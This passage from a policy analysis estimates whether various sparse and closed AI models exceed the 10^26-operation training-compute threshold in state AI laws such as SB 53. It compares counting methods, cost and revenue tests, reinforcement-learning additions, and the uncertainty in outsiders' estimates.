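| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^26 | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 | DeepSeek |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | 1.04 trillion | 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^26 | *Kimi K2*; AgentWiki |
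| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 2.8 trillion | 32 trillion (assumed) | 2.0 × 10^25 | 5.4 × 10^26 | Moonshot AI |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B-A17B) | 17 billion | 397 billion | 32 trillion (assumed) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^25 | Parameters in the model's name, from Epoch AI |
| K2-Horizon (375B-A23B) | 23 billion | 375 billion | 32 trillion (assumed) | 4.4 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^25 | *K2-Horizon* |
| Mistral Large 3 | 41 billion | 675 billion | 32 trillion (assumed) | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^26 | Parameters from Mistral |
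| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | 117 billion | – | 4.9 × 10^24 | up to 1.1 × 10^26 | Parameters from OpenAI; operations from Epoch AI |
| Qwen3-Max (closed) | – | about 1 trillion | 32 trillion (assumed) | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 (closed, probably sparse) | – | – | – | 5.0 × 10^26 | higher still | Epoch AI |

Most of these are plain 6ND counts, which leave out attention's comparisons between tokens. They also leave out later training, except where Epoch AI's estimates include it. Adding 20 percent, as for DeepSeek-V3, would not bring any model over the threshold on the performed-operations count.

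The next table applies the tests. Its cost columns assume $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, so 10^26 operations cost about $139 million. A model's cost is the same whichever count is used.

| Model | 10^26, performed | 10^26, dense-equivalent | Dense-equivalent 10^26 and $100 million | Performed 10^26 or $100 million | Developer's revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
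| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | No | Yes | No | No | Unknown |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | No | No | No | Unknown |
| Kimi K2.5 | No | Yes | No | No | Unknown |
| Kimi K3 | No | Yes | No | No, but yes at higher prices | Unknown |
| Qwen 3.5 | No | No, if under 42 trillion tokens | No | No | Yes |
| K2-Horizon | No | No, if under 44 trillion tokens | No | No | Unknown |
| Mistral Large 3 | No | Yes, if over 25 trillion tokens | No | No | Unknown |
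| gpt-oss-120b | No | Borderline | No | No | Yes |
| Qwen3-Max | Probably not | Probably | No | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes |

### The models whose result depends on the method

V4-Pro is the clearest case. It passed 10^26 on the dense-equivalent count after about 10.4 trillion tokens, a third of the way through its training. To reach 10^26 on the performed-operations count, DeepSeek would have had to train it on about 340 trillion tokens. No plausible error in the published figures would change the result on either count.

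K3's result is almost as certain, even though its number of training tokens is assumed. K3 would pass the threshold after 6 trillion tokens on one count and 160 trillion on the other, and developers of large models now train on amounts well between the two.

K2.5's dense-equivalent result also depends on adding the training stages together, because neither stage passes the threshold alone. K2's training comes to 9.7 × 10^25 operations on that count, and the further training that produced K2.5 adds 9.4 × 10^25. K2 fell short of the threshold by only about half a trillion training tokens.

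Qwen3-Max belongs in this group too, though with less certainty. Epoch AI says it has about one trillion parameters and estimates that its training used 1.5 × 10^25 operations. A dense model of that size would use that many operations on just 2.5 trillion tokens, so the estimate makes sense only if the model is sparse. Qwen 3.8, which Alibaba previewed in July 2026, has 2.4 trillion parameters and would pass 10^26 operations on the dense-equivalent count after about 7 trillion tokens.

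Whether Mistral Large 3 crosses the threshold on the dense-equivalent count depends on the assumed number of training tokens. If it was trained on 20 trillion tokens rather than 32 trillion, it would be below the threshold on both counts.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is harder to classify. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.9 × 10^24 operations. Multiplying that by 23, the ratio of total to active parameters, gives a dense-equivalent figure of 1.1 × 10^26, which is probably too high. Under 6ND, Epoch AI's estimate would correspond to 160 trillion tokens, several times what DeepSeek used. Either the estimate is too high or a good part of the computation went into something else, such as attention or generating text for reinforcement learning. Attention's comparisons shouldn't be multiplied by 23, because they would take no more operations if every expert were active.

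V4-Pro, K2.5, K3 and Qwen3-Max all come from Chinese companies. A state regulator that adopted the dense-equivalent count would therefore mostly extend the law to Chinese developers, and might have trouble enforcing it against them.

A threshold based on performed operations covers Grok 4 but not K2.5, although the two models have similar capabilities. On Epoch AI's capability score, which combines many benchmarks, K2.5 gets 148.2 and Grok 4 gets 147.4, a difference well within the error margins. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 86 times as many operations to train. The Grok 4 estimate could be far off, and Moonshot released K2.5 six months after Grok 4, when better training methods were available.

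### What the dollar tests would change

If the count includes only performed operations, requiring models to meet a $100 million cost threshold as well as the compute threshold changes nothing in the table. Grok 4 is the only model above 10^26, and at $2 per chip-hour its training would have cost about $690 million. This fits Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which puts the cost of training the most advanced models in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

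The same condition would matter a great deal if a regulator counted idle experts. V4-Pro's dense-equivalent count is three times the threshold, but at the rate used here its training cost about $13 million, compared with $8 million for K2.5 and $28 million for K3. A law that required both 10^26 operations and $100 million would exclude all three models whether or not it counted idle experts. V4-Pro's training would reach $100 million only if each chip rented for more than $15 an hour, which is higher than any H100 price quoted earlier. New York's original cost test would therefore have made the dispute over idle experts almost irrelevant to these models, but the current state laws have no cost test.

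K3 is the model that an "or" test would come closest to adding. Training it on an assumed 32 trillion tokens would cost far less than $100 million at $2 per chip-hour, and would reach that amount only at about $7.20. But if Moonshot's chips had averaged Beam's 18 percent utilization, training would have taken about 31 million chip-hours, or $106 million at the median price of $3.39.

GPT-5 would be a more likely addition if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 operations is right, though OpenAI hasn't published the model's design. At that scale, training would cost more than $100 million at any price above about $2.18 per GPU-hour.

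Alibaba easily passes the $500 million revenue test, but it has no duties under the state laws if none of its models exceeds 10^26 operations. If Qwen3-Max's idle experts counted, Alibaba would probably become a large frontier developer and have all of the laws' duties. DeepSeek and Moonshot would have at least the basic duties on the dense-equivalent count. Outsiders couldn't tell whether they also had the heavier duties of large frontier developers, because both companies are private and don't publish their accounts.

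### How many models does Epoch AI place above 10^26?

Two lists from Epoch AI together give training-compute figures above 10^26 operations for three models. The first, from about mid-2025, covers models above 10^25 operations and gives 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3 and 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The second adds Grok 4 at 5.0 × 10^26. It includes Claude Opus 4 but no longer gives a figure for it, so a stricter count would include only the two Grok models. In September 2026, Epoch AI still described Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

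The true number is almost certainly higher than three. Epoch AI identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above the threshold. It extrapolated from past growth to project about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The count of three is below 30 partly because developers disclose so little. Epoch AI's second list includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from 2026, but gives no operation count for any of them.

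Growth in training compute also points to a higher number. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace held, the largest training runs a year after Grok 4 would have used around 2.5 × 10^27 operations, 25 times the 10^26 threshold. A model trained with a tenth of that compute would still be at about 2.5 times the threshold.

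No published design confirms that any of the three models is sparse. The evidence is strongest for the two Grok models, because xAI published the weights of an earlier one, Grok-1, which was a mixture-of-experts model. Anthropic hasn't described Claude Opus 4's architecture. Outside analysts generally assume that leading closed models are sparse, since developers can charge less for a model that uses less compute per token.

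Whether idle experts are counted makes no legal difference for a model like Grok-3. The operations performed in training it already total more than four times the threshold, and including idle experts could only raise that total.

### Reinforcement learning moves sparse models toward the line

After 32 trillion tokens of pre-training, K3 would have about 8 × 10^25 operations left under the state laws' threshold, which also counts later training. Generating a token and then training on it takes about eight operations per active parameter, or roughly 830 billion for K3. The remaining operations would be enough to generate and train on about 96 trillion tokens.

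Moonshot's reinforcement learning was large but probably fell well short of that. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says the company created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in which the model attempts tasks, across training and evaluation. If each sandbox produced 100,000 tokens and Moonshot trained on all of them, the training would have taken about 4.3 × 10^24 operations, a fifth as many as pre-training. To use up the remaining room, Moonshot would have had to train on about 1.9 million tokens per sandbox, nearly twice the longest text K3 can handle.

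This calculation leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which can take a lot of compute in long attempts. The error is smaller for K3 than for most models because three-quarters of its attention layers keep a running summary of fixed size, so their work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

Moonshot trained nine teacher models for K3 with reinforcement learning, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into the released model. DeepSeek similarly trained separate specialist models for V4 and combined them through on-policy distillation, in which the student generates its own text and learns from how the teachers would have continued it.

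Under the state laws, a separate company's teacher probably doesn't count toward the student's total. The case for counting K3's nine teachers is stronger, because Moonshot made them itself as a step in making K3. A developer who left them out could report very little reinforcement learning for a model that depended on a lot of it. If all nine count, each would have to use about 9 × 10^24 operations, or 44 percent as many as pre-training, for K3 to reach the threshold.

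Closed models may already be closer to the threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 would have to be about 50% higher to pass it. Epoch AI believes OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because post-training was bringing better returns than more pre-training, and OpenAI couldn't expand post-training quickly enough to match GPT-4.5's total. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute.

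Training compute can also add up across versions. If a company releases several models built on the same pre-trained base, each with more reinforcement learning than the last, a later version may be a frontier model even if the first wasn't. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because they can't tell from a new version number whether the developer trained the model from scratch.

On the dense-equivalent count, much less later training can take a model over the threshold. K2 would have crossed 10^26 with reinforcement learning equal to about 3.4 percent of its pre-training compute.

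### How sure can an outsider be?

How well an outsider can answer this depends mostly on what the developer publishes. An outsider could in principle recalculate the compute for K2-Horizon's whole training run, because the developer released the training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints as well as the final weights. V4-Pro's published parameter and token counts give a good estimate of the compute used in pre-training, but not in the reinforcement learning that followed. The developer of a closed model may publish none of the figures the formula needs.

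Epoch AI labels its estimates by how far off they could be in either direction.

| Label | Stated error | Example | Range for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | gpt-oss-120b, 4.9 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | Kimi K2.5, 5.8 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^23 to 5.8 × 10^25 |
| Speculative | Factor of 30 | GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^24 to 2.0 × 10^27 |

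The first two examples stay below 10^26 even at the top of their ranges, and the published tokens and active parameters narrow K2.5's range much further. GPT-5's range runs from a fiftieth of the threshold to twenty times it, so the estimate doesn't show whether the model is covered. Grok 4 is probably above the threshold, but its estimate is also speculative, with a lower end of about 1.7 × 10^25. Grok-3 is a safer example because the mid-2025 list marks its figure as high-precision, and even a fourfold error would leave it above 10^26.

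The evidence on Claude Opus 4's training compute is thin. Epoch AI thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took between 1 and 4 × 10^25 operations, similar to GPT-4. It supposed that Claude Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version of that model and that Opus 4, the larger of the two, took more again. It therefore estimated 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations for Opus 4, or between half and twice the threshold. If Anthropic's other models were all smaller, the company's status as a frontier developer at the time would have depended on whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold.

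A developer's remark about cost gives only a rough estimate of a model's training compute. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From that, Epoch AI estimated that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 operations. This range spans a factor of nine, and only its upper end reaches the threshold.

When developers disclose nothing useful, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose training compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error among the examples it lists was for DeepSeek-V2, an earlier mixture-of-experts model. The estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 operations, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

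DeepSeek-V2 is only one example, but there is good reason to expect the method to overestimate computation for other sparse models too. The method assumes a typical relationship between computation and performance, and a sparse design gets more performance from each operation. A closed sparse model that appears to have used 1.5 × 10^26 operations might therefore have used far fewer, or about 3.3 × 10^25 if the error were as large as DeepSeek-V2's. Epoch AI didn't apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they use extra computation when answering, which makes their performance an even less reliable guide to training computation.

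Company spending is also a poor substitute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that most of the computing budget goes to other things, such as experiments. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research computing in 2025. At $139 million for 10^26 operations, that would buy 65 times the threshold, but the estimate for GPT-5 is only about 1 percent of that many operations. Someone who knew OpenAI's budget but not how it was divided could easily have placed GPT-5 far above 10^26.

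### What developers have said about their own coverage

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have stated a model's operation count in a document published under SB 53. The law doesn't require developers to disclose that count, and even a large developer's transparency report doesn't have to include active parameter or token counts.

Developers have said more about whether the law covers them as companies. In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework that it presented as its way of complying with SB 53, in effect accepting that it is a large frontier developer. But a company needs only one model above 10^26 operations to be covered, so this doesn't show which of its models cross the threshold. Companies may also publish safety documents for smaller models voluntarily, and many did so before any law required it.

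A developer's silence doesn't show whether its model crosses a threshold either. A developer can lawfully publish nothing about a sparse model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, but it breaks the law if it publishes nothing about one trained with 1.2 × 10^26. An outsider who can estimate the count only to within a factor of ten can't distinguish the two cases. A regulator could do so by asking for the developer's own calculation, including the number of active parameters, the tokens in each stage and the treatment of any teacher models.
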